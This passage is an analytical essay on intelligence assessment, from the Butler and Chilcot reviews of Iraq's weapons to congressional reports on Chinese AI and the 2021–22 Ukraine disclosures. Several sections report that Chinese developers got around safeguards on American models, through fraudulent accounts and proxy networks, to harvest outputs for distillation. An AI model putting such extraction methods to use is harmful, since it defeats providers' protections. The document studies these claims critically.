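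Plague is Butler's clearest example. In 1990 a few reports of doubtful quality suggested that Iraq might use it as a weapon, and the government rightly took precautions. Little evidence arrived over the next 12 years, and most of it was old or unconvincing. Yet the JIC kept plague in its assessments until March 2003, usually saying that Iraq "possibly" had it. The Defence Intelligence Staff wrote "probably", despite the caution of Jones's branch. Officials explained to Butler that no new information had categorically ruled out the 1990 reports. A powdered form of mustard gas had caused similar alarm in 1990, but the JIC stopped mentioning it after February 1993, even though inspectors had not accounted for that either.

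Butler also noticed that past underestimates had influenced the JIC for longer than past overestimates. He asked that it study both kinds of mistake.

### The inspectors and the missing reassessment

Most of what Britain knew about Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs between 1991 and 1998 came from United Nations inspectors. Butler concluded that they and the International Atomic Energy Agency had been "more effective than was realised at the time" in dismantling and holding back the programs. By one account given to his committee, all the chemical and biological agents that the inspectors had not accounted for when they left would have fitted into a petrol tanker. That amount would have been easy to hide but of limited use against an invading army.

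The inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no current chemical, biological or nuclear programs. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), led by Sir John Chilcot, who had also served on Butler's committee, examined how the JIC reacted. In February 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reminded Blair that material being unaccounted for did not mean that Iraq had it. The JIC did not change its view. When intelligence suggested that Saddam was confident the inspectors would find nothing, officials concluded that he trusted his hiding places. John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC at the time, recalled a general belief that the weapons were there and that the inspectors weren't much use.

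Chilcot found that neither the JIC nor policy officials had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons or programs. In the inquiry's *Executive Summary*, he concluded that the JIC should have formally reassessed its judgments after Blix's report of 14 February or, at the latest, after his report of 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

A reassessment might not have changed the main conclusion. Iraq had lied before, the inspectors had found banned work on missiles, and Blix privately suspected that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. But the JIC would have had to notice how much it was inferring from Iraq's past behaviour, and SIS might have rechecked its sources before the war instead of after it.

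### The government's reply of March 2005

In March 2005 the government answered the Committee of Privy Counsellors point by point in an implementation paper. It accepted the criticism about worst cases and said the JIC would normally aim to present the "most likely" case. When the JIC also described the worst case, it would clearly label it as such.

| Weakness | Change announced in 2005 |
|---|---|
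| Poor checks on human sources | A senior SIS officer oversees the quality of reports and the evaluation of sources full time |
| Experts could not see a vital report | The agencies can widen the distribution of sensitive reports when necessary |
| Little capacity to challenge drafts | The Assessments Staff grows by about a third and gains a standing challenge team |
| Uneven training and careers for analysts | A Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis advises on recruitment, methods and training |
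| Readers could not see how thin the evidence was | An "Assessment Base" box describes the intelligence and other information used |
| Dissents went unrecorded | The JIC chairman notes them on the face of an assessment when members cannot agree |
| Old judgments survived unexamined | Drafters must review past judgments and historic evidence |

An increase of a third on a staff of 30 meant about ten more people. The challenge team was a bolder step than the WMD Commission had advised for the United States, because it made criticism a permanent job. But the government also asked the team to co-ordinate regular papers on unstable countries and on threats expected in the coming year. People who spend part of their time looking for threats may be slow to tell colleagues that a threat is exaggerated.

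The new rule on dissents might not have helped Jones, because it applies when JIC members disagree and he was not a member. If the members agree, alternative views go into the minutes, which a minister who reads the assessment may never see. The Ministry of Defence did create a confidential channel for staff like him to raise professional concerns.

The government's promise to label worst-case estimates also fell short of what Butler had wanted, because it did not mention later papers. He had asked that every later paper drawing on such an estimate repeat the label, since the JIC had gone wrong by leaving it out. The instruction to review old judgments may partly fill this gap, if the drafters check whether each estimate began as a worst case.

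Butler suggested that the Cabinet Office consider appointing a distinguished scientist as a part-time adviser to question accepted views. The government declined because its Chief Scientific Adviser, David King, already advised the Cabinet Office. Instead, it added an officer with scientific experience to the staff's weapons team.

Such advice has a mixed record. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert insisted that an object photographed on a German test stand could not be a rocket. He knew only about solid fuel, and the V-2 ran on liquid fuel. Lord Cherwell, one of the past Cabinet Office advisers whom Butler cited as a model, also doubted the V-2. An eminent computer scientist who has never trained a large model could make the same kind of mistake about a Chinese laboratory. Butler's suggestion of occasional outside review on technical subjects would suit AI better, because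 the JIC could choose different reviewers for each question. The government did not take up this suggestion in its reply.

### British assessment since 2005

The drafters now work for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose head also chairs the JIC and ranks as a permanent secretary, the highest grade in the civil service. This helps to address Butler's worry that several members of the committee outranked its chairman. It also means the person who runs the drafting staff chairs the committee that reviews their drafts.

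The Professional Head's office is now PHIA, the body responsible for the Probability Yardstick. In March 2025 it published common standards that require assessments to be free from political influence, draw on all relevant sources and carry full references (PHIA, 2025). A reviewer could use those references to discover that an alarming figure began as a worst case. PHIA also offers analysts a training and career framework, which it hopes to turn into a formal qualification, according to its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*.

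The Joint Intelligence Organisation has also been recruiting technical specialists. Its *Principal Intelligence Analyst, Science & Technology* (2026) advertised a full-time post in January at £62,988 to £68,558 a year. A specialist among the drafters can correct errors before a paper reaches the committee, while an occasional adviser would often be too late.

Defence Online (2026) reported that in December 2025 the Ministry of Defence put all its intelligence units under one command, the Military Intelligence Services. This should help its own experts share information. It would not have helped Jones, because the report he needed belonged to SIS, which is outside the ministry. *New Head of the Joint Intelligence Organisation Appointed* names Adrian Bird, the head of Defence Intelligence, as the next JIC chair. His appointment may do more to bring the ministry's experts into the committee's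 work.

The public has very little evidence on whether JIC assessments have become more accurate. The assessments are secret, and those Chilcot studied date from 2000 to 2005, so his findings are not a test of the reforms. Readers of the Butler Review disagreed about how much needed reforming. Davies observed that Butler had set Iraq beside four successes, on Libya, Iran, North Korea and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which made the failure look like an exception. Hennessy thought Butler had revealed a systems failure at the heart of British intelligence.

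The four successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Butler acknowledged that he had picked cases he could discuss openly because intelligence had helped to expose the programs. All four involved real programs or a real network, so they cannot show how often the JIC wrongly concludes that a country has a program. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the Joint Intelligence Organisation, could ask for a private audit of past forecasts, like the one Mandel and Barnes carried out in Canada.

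### British and American rules on worst cases

British analysts are supposed to start from the most likely case and label any departure from it. The nine American tradecraft standards don't deal with worst cases directly, but they require analysts to say how likely each judgment is, so a reader should be able to recognise a worst case by its low probability.

The British rule makes it harder to present a worst case as the expected one, but the most likely case can still have less than a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the JIC sees a 40% chance that a Chinese laboratory is a year behind its American rivals, a 35% chance that it is six months behind and a 25% chance that it has caught up. The most likely case is a lag of a year, but there is a 60% chance that the laboratory is closer than that. A minister who heard only the most likely case would underestimate that risk.

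An American analyst could make the opposite mistake while following the rules on wording. If the paper opens with the possibility that the laboratory has caught up, the president may remember little else, even if the analyst correctly calls that possibility "unlikely".

Neither rule would have led analysts to conclude in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons, since most sincerely thought it had some. But they would have made it harder to keep plague on the list for 12 years, because someone would have had to label it a worst case or give it a probability. The rules also work better together. The JIC could give all three possibilities with their probabilities and label the last as the worst case, and anyone who quoted that case in a later paper would have to repeat both the label and the 25%.

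## Congressional assessments of Chinese AI

The rules on worst cases bind only the intelligence agencies. Congress produces its own assessments of foreign threats, through its committees and commissions of outsiders, and these do not have to follow ICD 203. They are public and usually recommend a response, so they can influence laws and budgets directly. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) called China's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing" on the subject. A president who asks for an estimate of Chinese AI may already have heard such warnings for years, as President Bush had about Iraq.

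Congressional committees both describe threats and recommend responses, whereas intelligence analysts by custom leave the response to others. Committee members may have chosen their response before assessing the threat. This is normal in politics, but it gives them a reason to prefer alarming evidence.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

In a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that no country besides the established nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada in the next 15 years. Many Republicans in Congress wanted a national missile defense and thought the estimate complacent. Congress set up a commission of nine outsiders with access to secret intelligence, chaired by the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld. In July 1998 the commissioners reported unanimously that North Korea and Iran could each inflict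 major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. They added that the United States might not notice such a decision for several years.

The commissioners reasoned from what these countries could do. Analysts had looked for programs like the American and Soviet ones, with many tests and high standards of accuracy and safety. The commissioners pointed out that a poorer country might accept an unreliable missile, buy parts and advice abroad, and hide the work. This was a real gap in the estimate. On 31 August, less than seven weeks after they reported, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but American analysts had not expected the rocket to have one, and the launch made the commission look prescient.

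Its forecast did less well. Five years later none of the three countries had such a missile, and the 1995 estimate was still correct when its 15 years ended in 2010. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, 19 years after the commission reported, and Iran had still not tested one by 2025. A defender could answer that the five years ran from a decision, which may have come late. But then almost nothing could have proved the commissioners wrong, because outsiders did not know when the clock had started. Their forecast also left out half of the calculation:

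chance of a missile = chance of a decision to build it × chance of success after that decision

If there is a 30% chance that a government has decided to build a missile, and a 50% chance that it would then succeed within five years, the chance that it will have the missile in five years is 15%. Leaders who hear only that the country could succeed within five years of a decision do not learn how likely it is that the government has made that decision.

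The agencies changed their methods in response. Their new estimate in 1999 gave more prominence to missiles that countries "could" develop, and some analysts objected in the text that this gave too much credence to implausible ones. Congress made national missile defence official policy the same year. Unlike Team B, the commission had a mixed membership, including the physicist Richard Garwin, a critic of the defences that others used the report to promote. Even a balanced panel can reach alarming conclusions if it mainly considers what a rival could do.

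### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws. The commission is permanent, and the party leaders in Congress choose its 12 members. On 19 November 2024 it made 32 recommendations, the first of which was a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts, and to give AI equipment the highest priority rating in defence procurement.

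They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different thresholds, because a system could match most people in every domain without beating the best of them at everything. Officials could therefore disagree about whether anyone had built AGI.

The commissioners assumed in their recommendation that China was racing too, but they offered little evidence for this. SpaceNews reported that they attributed China's progress in AI and other technologies to state-led investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies. Such spending shows that Beijing considers AI important, but not that Chinese leaders have decided to build AGI or have concentrated chips and researchers in one project. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told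 Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report did not support this claim. The Rumsfeld Commission had at least made its forecast conditional on a decision, whereas Helberg spoke as if China had already made one.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would respond to an American crash program and might sabotage it before it succeeded. If so, a project that the United States began because it wrongly believed China had one could give China a reason to start its own, or to attack. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because its founders feared a German bomb that Germany never came close to building.

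The commissioners could have argued that the United States should want AGI first whatever China is doing. That argument would be coherent, but it would depend on the benefits and dangers of AGI and would not require claiming that a rival was close behind.

### How the commission now describes Chinese aims

Sixteen months later the commission published a staff paper, *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), that describes Chinese policy very differently. It found that Beijing's organising principle is to spread AI throughout the economy. Chinese laboratories share their models openly, companies adapt them for factories and robots, and the data from that use improves the next models. Luong left open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips. Under ICD 203, intelligence analysts should acknowledge this kind of uncertainty about motives.

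Luong also noted that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can be translated as either "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Chinese documents use it for AI with broad abilities, without equating those abilities with human intelligence. An analyst who always translated it as AGI would wrongly conclude that many ordinary industrial plans include AGI programs.

The paper's figures also fit poorly with a Chinese crash program. In Luong's comparison for 2025, the largest American training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used by the largest Chinese one. Four American companies made at least $350 billion in capital investments that year, while China's main cloud providers made less than $40 billion. In a footnote, Luong gave an alternative estimate of $98 billion for China, which would cut the ratio from almost nine to one to less than four to one.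 Because these are public estimates, they cannot rule out a secret project, but they make a very large one less likely.

In the summary, Luong writes that Chinese laboratories "developed" advances that are now industry standards. In the body of the paper, however, Luong explains that DeepSeek popularized but did not invent the best-known of these, a design that activates only part of a model for each word. The summary's exaggeration would lead a hurried reader to overrate Chinese laboratories.

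The commissioners have continued to state predictions as certainties. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes them as writing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy". They did not say how likely this was or how large a lead it would require.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack", from chips to finished models, and another on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission thinks that Chinese open-weight models may endanger American data and networks. It wants independent safety tests and time-limited permits before anyone uses these models in critical infrastructure, national security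 or work with sensitive personal data. The commission's emphasis has moved from who builds AGI first to who controls the technology that everyone uses. These claims are easier to check than claims about a secret race.

The commission's advocacy may also limit the evidence it can gather. Its members visited China in July 2026 for the first time in seven years, and its vice chairman, Mike Kuiken, complained that they could not arrange many of the meetings they wanted. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, quotes Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology, who said that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. He added that Beijing would see it as risky to let technology executives speak frankly to the commission's members.

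### The DeepSeek report of April 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American investors with R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. On 16 April the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee wrote that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create R1.

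This sentence partly meets the standards of ICD 203, because it presents the claim as a judgment and gives a likelihood. But "highly likely" comes from the British scale rather than the American one, and the committee did not give a figure. The report's subtitle drops the caution and calls DeepSeek the Chinese Communist Party's "latest tool for spying, stealing, and subverting" export controls. Some headlines in the president's daily brief before the Iraq war also claimed more than the text beneath them.

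The committee relied heavily on OpenAI, which told it that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI was best placed to know, since it held the account records, but it was also DeepSeek's competitor. An analyst following ICD 203 would have to make both points when describing the source.

R1's predecessor, V3, often identified itself as ChatGPT, but either deliberate distillation or training on web pages containing ChatGPT's output could have caused this. DeepSeek later wrote that the web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added such answers. Account records showing thousands of systematic questions would be much better evidence of deliberate distillation, because they would be hard to explain as an accident. The word "unlawful" needed separate support, since a customer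 who breaks a company's terms of service has not necessarily broken the law.

### Two witnesses in April 2026

Exactly a year later, the same committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The title implied that China's progress depended on theft, but two witnesses disagreed about how much of that progress theft could explain.

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, and only afterwards quoted the committee's "highly likely". He also said that independent reporting had corroborated the claim, citing two articles whose headlines are about an OpenAI investigation and a White House official's statement. One company's accusation can look like several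 sources in this way, as Curveball's reports did.

Mahmood described Chinese AI development as "largely founded" on distillation, but acknowledged that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. His basis for the first claim is unclear if he could not estimate distillation's effect.

His best argument was that the leading Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American ones. He thought distillation would naturally produce such a steady lag, while independent innovation would be very unlikely to do so. He is right that distillation would cause a lag, because a laboratory cannot copy a model before it appears. But engineers who read American papers, or learn from a new product what is possible, would also lag behind. The lag has also not been especially steady, since the Epoch AI analysis he cited for the seven-month average gives a range of four to 14 months.

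Elsewhere he reasoned from what China could do, much as the Rumsfeld Commission had. About 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and he inferred that most are Chinese citizens. Because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, he concluded that they have little choice but to comply. The law gives Beijing a means of pressure, but it is not evidence of how many researchers Beijing has approached or how many have agreed to help.

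Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accepted that distillation was serious and that American companies should prevent it, but argued that it can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. He pointed to methods that Chinese laboratories had published and American researchers recognised as real innovations, and noted that as many as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese. He gave several reasons why China has kept close, including efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation. His testimony comes much closer than Mahmood's to meeting the ICD 203 standard on analysis of alternatives.

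Chan was less careful about intentions. He said without qualification that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, though he noted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and some other companies talk of it. He relied on national plans to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and public services. Published plans are good evidence of a government's priorities but weak evidence against a secret program, so it would have been easier to defend the claim that AGI was "very likely" not the goal. He did find a "Manhattan Project-like" program in China, but its aim was to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips.

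The two men agreed that China was several months behind, but their disagreement matters most for predicting its future progress. If Mahmood is right, the United States can widen the gap by stopping the copying, whereas Chan's view implies that better defences would slow China but its laboratories would keep advancing.

### The joint report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on the CCP and the Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The select committee claims in the headline of its release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Over seven months the investigators got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified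 briefings and consulted leading AI developers.

The committees stated in their third finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The House Homeland Security Committee cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest American models' answers. This is good evidence that extraction occurred, but the number of fraudulent accounts doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from them, and "much" could mean a fifth or four-fifths. The committees also didn't state how likely the finding was to be true. They could have made it testable by estimating how many months further behind Chinese laboratories would be if those laboratories lost access to American models.

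The volume of copying seems to be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model. Mahmood cited figures from Anthropic, which counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and the remaining fifth or so to the other developers it identified. Yet the Chinese models that have come closest to the American frontier are mostly from other companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic's records do not cover copying from its competitors, however, and a few well-chosen answers may teach a model more than a million routine ones.

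The chairmen also wrote in their foreword that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Part of their evidence was a report by an unnamed American developer, which found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. In October, however, Barry had put the Z.ai model's lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. The difference is small and depends on the tests, but the chairmen presented one side as settled.

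The report has a classified annex, which may contain better evidence for its findings. Members with access can check this, but the public and most outside engineers cannot. Brian Jones similarly could not check some of the evidence behind the British dossier in 2002. The chairmen could tell readers which findings depend on the annex, and how confident they are in each, without revealing secrets.

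The claim that China mainly copies may underestimate China, even though it sounds hostile. A developer cannot overtake a model just by copying it, so officials who accept the claim may stop looking for original Chinese work. Suppose American companies block nearly all distillation, and officials expect China's lag to grow from four months to a year. If it stays at four months, the simplest explanation is that Chinese engineers were better than officials thought. But officials who are sure that China cannot innovate may instead assume the worst and wrongly conclude that it has a spy in an American laboratory or a secret project of its own.

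### Evidence from companies with interests

American AI companies supplied much of the evidence on distillation because they run the models that Chinese laboratories copy. They would also benefit from a government warning against Chinese open-weight models, which compete with their own. The chairmen found that the low price of the Chinese models was helping to drive their adoption in the United States.

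Some companies have a commercial reason to discourage alarm about Chinese AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* contrasts Anthropic's position with that of Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November. Anthropic argues for using a limited window to protect the American lead in computing, while Huang argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to supply itself. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, and Nvidia wants to sell chips to the companies that build them. Either could be right, but a committee that heard from only one would get a one-sided account.

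Much of the companies' evidence exists nowhere else, so rejecting it would be foolish. A committee could instead ask the National Security Agency or CAISI to examine the account records and report whether they support the company's conclusion. The joint advisory that three agencies issued in September partly serves this purpose, and it gives the claim of large-scale copying more weight than OpenAI's word alone did in 2025.

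### The case for congressional assessments

Congress has good reasons to assess Chinese AI itself rather than rely on the intelligence agencies. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken recalls that Congress created the review commission to monitor both China and the executive branch. A president can dismiss the leaders of the NIC, as Gabbard's removal of them showed, but cannot dismiss a committee chairman. If an administration pressed analysts to play down Chinese progress, Congress might be the only part of the government able to object in public.

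These bodies also make more of their work public than the agencies do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held six public hearings with 50 witnesses for its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) and posted the transcripts. A Republican and a Democrat jointly chair each of its hearings. The select committee heard Chan as well as Mahmood. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some witnesses at another of the committee's hearings, in June, cautioned against broad measures aimed at China. Anyone can check Mahmood's footnotes and see that two of his sources lead back to interested parties, whereas outsiders can rarely check the sources of an NIE.

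Committees can also find things that the agencies miss. The Rumsfeld Commission was right that analysts had expected poorer countries to build missiles the American way. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned about equipment from China's Huawei, and Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove Huawei's and ZTE's equipment from American networks. In 2026 the House investigators obtained internal evaluations showing how American companies choose Chinese models, a subject that foreign intelligence agencies are poorly placed to study. But the chairmen cite only early warnings that they consider vindicated, so their examples cannot show how often Congress raises false alarms.

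An NIE has to include agencies' alternative views, but a committee's majority can publish a report without answering a witness who disagreed, so readers may not learn of the dissent. Congress could voluntarily adopt a few of the agencies' rules by asking its committees and commissions to give a likelihood for each main finding, disclose when a source competes with the company it accuses, and print the best opposing testimony beside the finding. It could also ask the NIC for a short written reply to any report that describes an imminent Chinese breakthrough. The 1999 missile estimate shows the risk that the agencies will adopt a committee's framing of a question instead of correcting it. The NIC should therefore have to address separately the chance that China has decided to attempt the breakthrough and the chance that the attempt would succeed, because the Rumsfeld Commission did not separate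 the equivalent chances for missiles.

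## Publishing intelligence, from the Iraq dossiers to Ukraine

Intelligence agencies write for a small circle of officials, unlike congressional committees, which write for the public. A government that wants to use the agencies' work in public therefore has to rewrite it, usually while arguing for a policy. The British and American governments did this four times before they invaded Iraq, and each time they published claims firmer than the intelligence behind them. In the winter of 2021–22 they released secret intelligence to warn, correctly, that Russia was about to invade Ukraine.

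### The September 2002 dossier

Blair announced on 3 September 2002 that he would publish a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that the government designed it to "make the case" for urgent action, and wanted readers to see it as the JIC's work so that it would carry authority. Some officials doubted the evidence was good enough. In August the Foreign Office's press secretary, John Williams, had told the Foreign Secretary that releasing it would be a bad idea because the evidence would not convince the public.

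The claim about chemical weapons grew stronger in two steps. In August the Defence Intelligence Staff thought Iraq could begin making mustard gas at any time and nerve agents within weeks. In the dossier's summary, the JIC judged that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents. Blair then wrote in the foreword that it had beyond doubt continued to produce weapons. New reports, some of which SIS later withdrew, help to explain the first step, but nothing in the JIC's judgments supported Blair's change from agents to weapons. A weapon needs both an agent, which is the poison, and a shell or warhead that can spread it. The JIC had a report suggesting that Iraq had lost the ability to make effective warheads of this kind and would need six months to recover it, but the drafters left it out.

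Blair went further when he presented the dossier to Parliament on 24 September.

| Subject | In JIC papers or the dossier | In Blair's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence | "Intelligence remains limited" | "Extensive, detailed and authoritative" |
| Nuclear equipment | Iraq had attempted to buy it | Iraq "has bought or attempted to buy" it |
| Time to a nuclear weapon | None while sanctions worked, or one to two years if Iraq could buy the nuclear material and other essential parts abroad | "A year or two" if Iraq could buy the material |
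| Old chemical stocks | Unaccounted for | "Missing and unaccounted for" |

The draft speech had only "extensive and detailed", and the inquiry could not establish who added "authoritative". Salon (2004) pointed out that the dossier also omitted the JIC's statement of 9 September that Iraq's production of the nerve agents sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of ingredients.

Members of Parliament also drew alarming conclusions. William Hague, a former Conservative leader, argued that intelligence agencies had underestimated almost every country that went on to build a nuclear weapon, so Parliament should be suspicious of any estimate that a weapon was several years away. Blair entirely agreed. Past underestimates are a good reason to widen an estimate's range, but by Hague's reasoning any reassuring estimate would be cause for alarm.

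Blair defended the dossier in July 2004 by saying that it had reached no startling conclusion and that inquiries had found no one lied. Butler supported much of this. He thought the dossier generally reflected earlier JIC assessments fairly, and that its judgments went to, but not beyond, the outer limits of the intelligence. Blair's defence answers the charge that the intelligence was invented, but does not explain why readers never learned how thin the evidence was.

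The dossier also made it harder to correct the mistake. Chilcot found that the government used it as part of the baseline for judging Iraq's later statements and the success of the inspections. By the end of January 2003, Iraq had counted 518 inspections since late November and said they covered every site that the United States and Britain had named. Officials had published claims that inspectors could check, but the results did not change their minds.

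### The February 2003 dossier

In late January 2003 British officials gave a second paper to six Sunday newspaper journalists who were flying to Washington with Blair. It described how Iraq hid its weapons from inspectors. Most of the first and third parts came from SIS. A government communications team had incorporated an article by an academic, Ibrahim al-Marashi, into the second part, on Iraq's security services, without crediting him. Colleagues who checked the draft assumed that this text came from government sources.

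Blair told Parliament on 3 February that the government had issued "further intelligence". Powell recommended the paper to the UN Security Council on 5 February, and Channel 4 News reported the copying the next day. The team had also changed some of the wording. Al-Marashi had written that one Iraqi agency aided opposition groups in hostile countries, which the team changed to supporting terrorist organisations. The government maintained that the changes matched information from other sources. Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee called the paper's effect "almost wholly counter-productive".

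On 11 February Sir David Omand, who coordinated security and intelligence in the Cabinet Office, told the team to clear the exact wording of any published intelligence with the agency that supplied it and with the Assessments Staff. This rule would probably have exposed the copied pages, because no agency could have vouched for them. But officials can approve every sentence in a document that misleads as a whole, as the JIC had done in September.

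### The American white paper

In October 2002, a week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA published an unclassified version of the NIE as a white paper. The Carnegie Endowment compared the two and concluded that the agencies had gotten the intelligence wrong, and that both they and politicians had misrepresented it.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the agencies wrote in the secret version, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents. In the public version, a white paper, they deleted "We assess that", which turned a judgment into a statement of fact. They also removed the admission that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile, according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified documents,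 noted that the white paper also left out dissents. The CIA acknowledged that some specialists disagreed about the aluminium tubes, but readers could not tell that these included the government's main nuclear experts.

The white paper appeared to summarise the coordinated judgment in the National Intelligence Estimate, but it may not have begun as a summary. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados describes a draft from July 2002, about two months before Congress insisted on the estimate, and treats it as evidence that the campaign for war came before the analysis. A more innocent explanation is that the agencies had been writing about Iraq for years and could have drafted a public paper from existing work.

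### Powell's speech to the United Nations

Colin Powell had his speech of 5 February 2003 checked more carefully than either government had checked its dossiers. On 31 January, analysts in his department's intelligence bureau objected to 38 claims in the draft, and his staff removed or altered 28 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq*. The review improved the speech, but the reviewers had no means of detecting some falsehoods, such as Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories.

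It also failed on a point that the reviewers did understand. Powell told the Security Council that Iraq made the tubes to much tighter tolerances than the United States required for comparable rockets. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares this with a memo of 3 February, in which Powell's analysts called the claim their key remaining concern. They had told him that a comparable American rocket used the same alloy and had similar tolerances. Powell did admit that experts disagreed about the tubes, but he then used a false comparison to settle the dispute.

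Powell said his speech contained "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". *This Day In History* contrasts that phrase with his analysts' warnings. Asked in 2004 whether the errors affected credibility, he answered "Sure", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *State Dept. warned of errors in case-for-war speech*.

### Butler's rules for public use

Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors drew three rules from the September dossier, and the government accepted them. A government that publishes intelligence should explain the limits of that intelligence, clearly separate assessment from advocacy, and keep the JIC's name off documents that argue the government's case. The reason for the third rule was that readers had relied on the intelligence more than it justified. Ministers could instead publish their own paper drawing on intelligence, once the JIC had approved the intelligence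 in it.

The third rule protects the JIC from political controversy, but it would not have stopped the worst exaggeration, because that appeared in a foreword Blair had signed himself. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain’s intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war* notes that his claim of a "current and serious threat" to Britain did not reflect the JIC's view that Iraq's ambitions concerned its own region and its internal enemies. Downing Street had shown the JIC's chairman the foreword and expected him to raise any concerns. Chilcot thought the JIC should have made clear that its assessments did not put the matter beyond doubt. Butler's rules therefore work only if the JIC also corrects ministers who misstate its findings.

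The government departed from the third rule in August 2013, when David Cameron asked Parliament to support military action against Syria over a chemical attack near Damascus. It published a letter from the JIC's chairman, which judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. The letter was a separate document with a stated likelihood, as Butler would have wanted, but it carried the JIC's name. Parliament voted against Cameron by 285 to 272. Many members had other objections, including doubts about what an attack would achieve, but Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

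### Releasing secrets before the invasion of Ukraine

In autumn 2021 American agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. President Joe Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow in early November to warn the Kremlin, and the DNI, Avril Haines, briefed NATO allies privately that month. Biden also approved a campaign of strategic declassification, the deliberate release of secret intelligence to influence a rival, allies or the public. National Security Council staff, under his adviser Jake Sullivan, proposed what to release, and the agencies that had collected the information reviewed the wording and could object. British ministers and intelligence chiefs ran a similar effort.

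Officials protected their sources by publishing conclusions without the intercepts or agents' reports behind them. They released satellite photographs similar to those sold commercially, and gave trusted allies more detail in private.

| Date | What officials disclosed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022 | Russia invaded on 24 February with a force of about that size |
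| 14 January 2022 | Russian operatives were ready to stage an incident in eastern Ukraine as a pretext | Separatists backed by Russia staged several in February |
| 22 January | Moscow was considering a former Ukrainian member of parliament as head of a puppet government | Russia never took Kyiv, so the claim went untested |
| 3 February | Russia planned a fake video of an attack, with corpses and actors | Nothing so elaborate appeared, though separatists released cruder fakes |
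| 18 February | Biden was convinced that President Vladimir Putin had decided to invade | The invasion began six days later |

The two governments hoped to deter Putin, spoil any pretext he invented, persuade allies to prepare sanctions, and give Ukraine time to get ready.

### What the disclosures achieved

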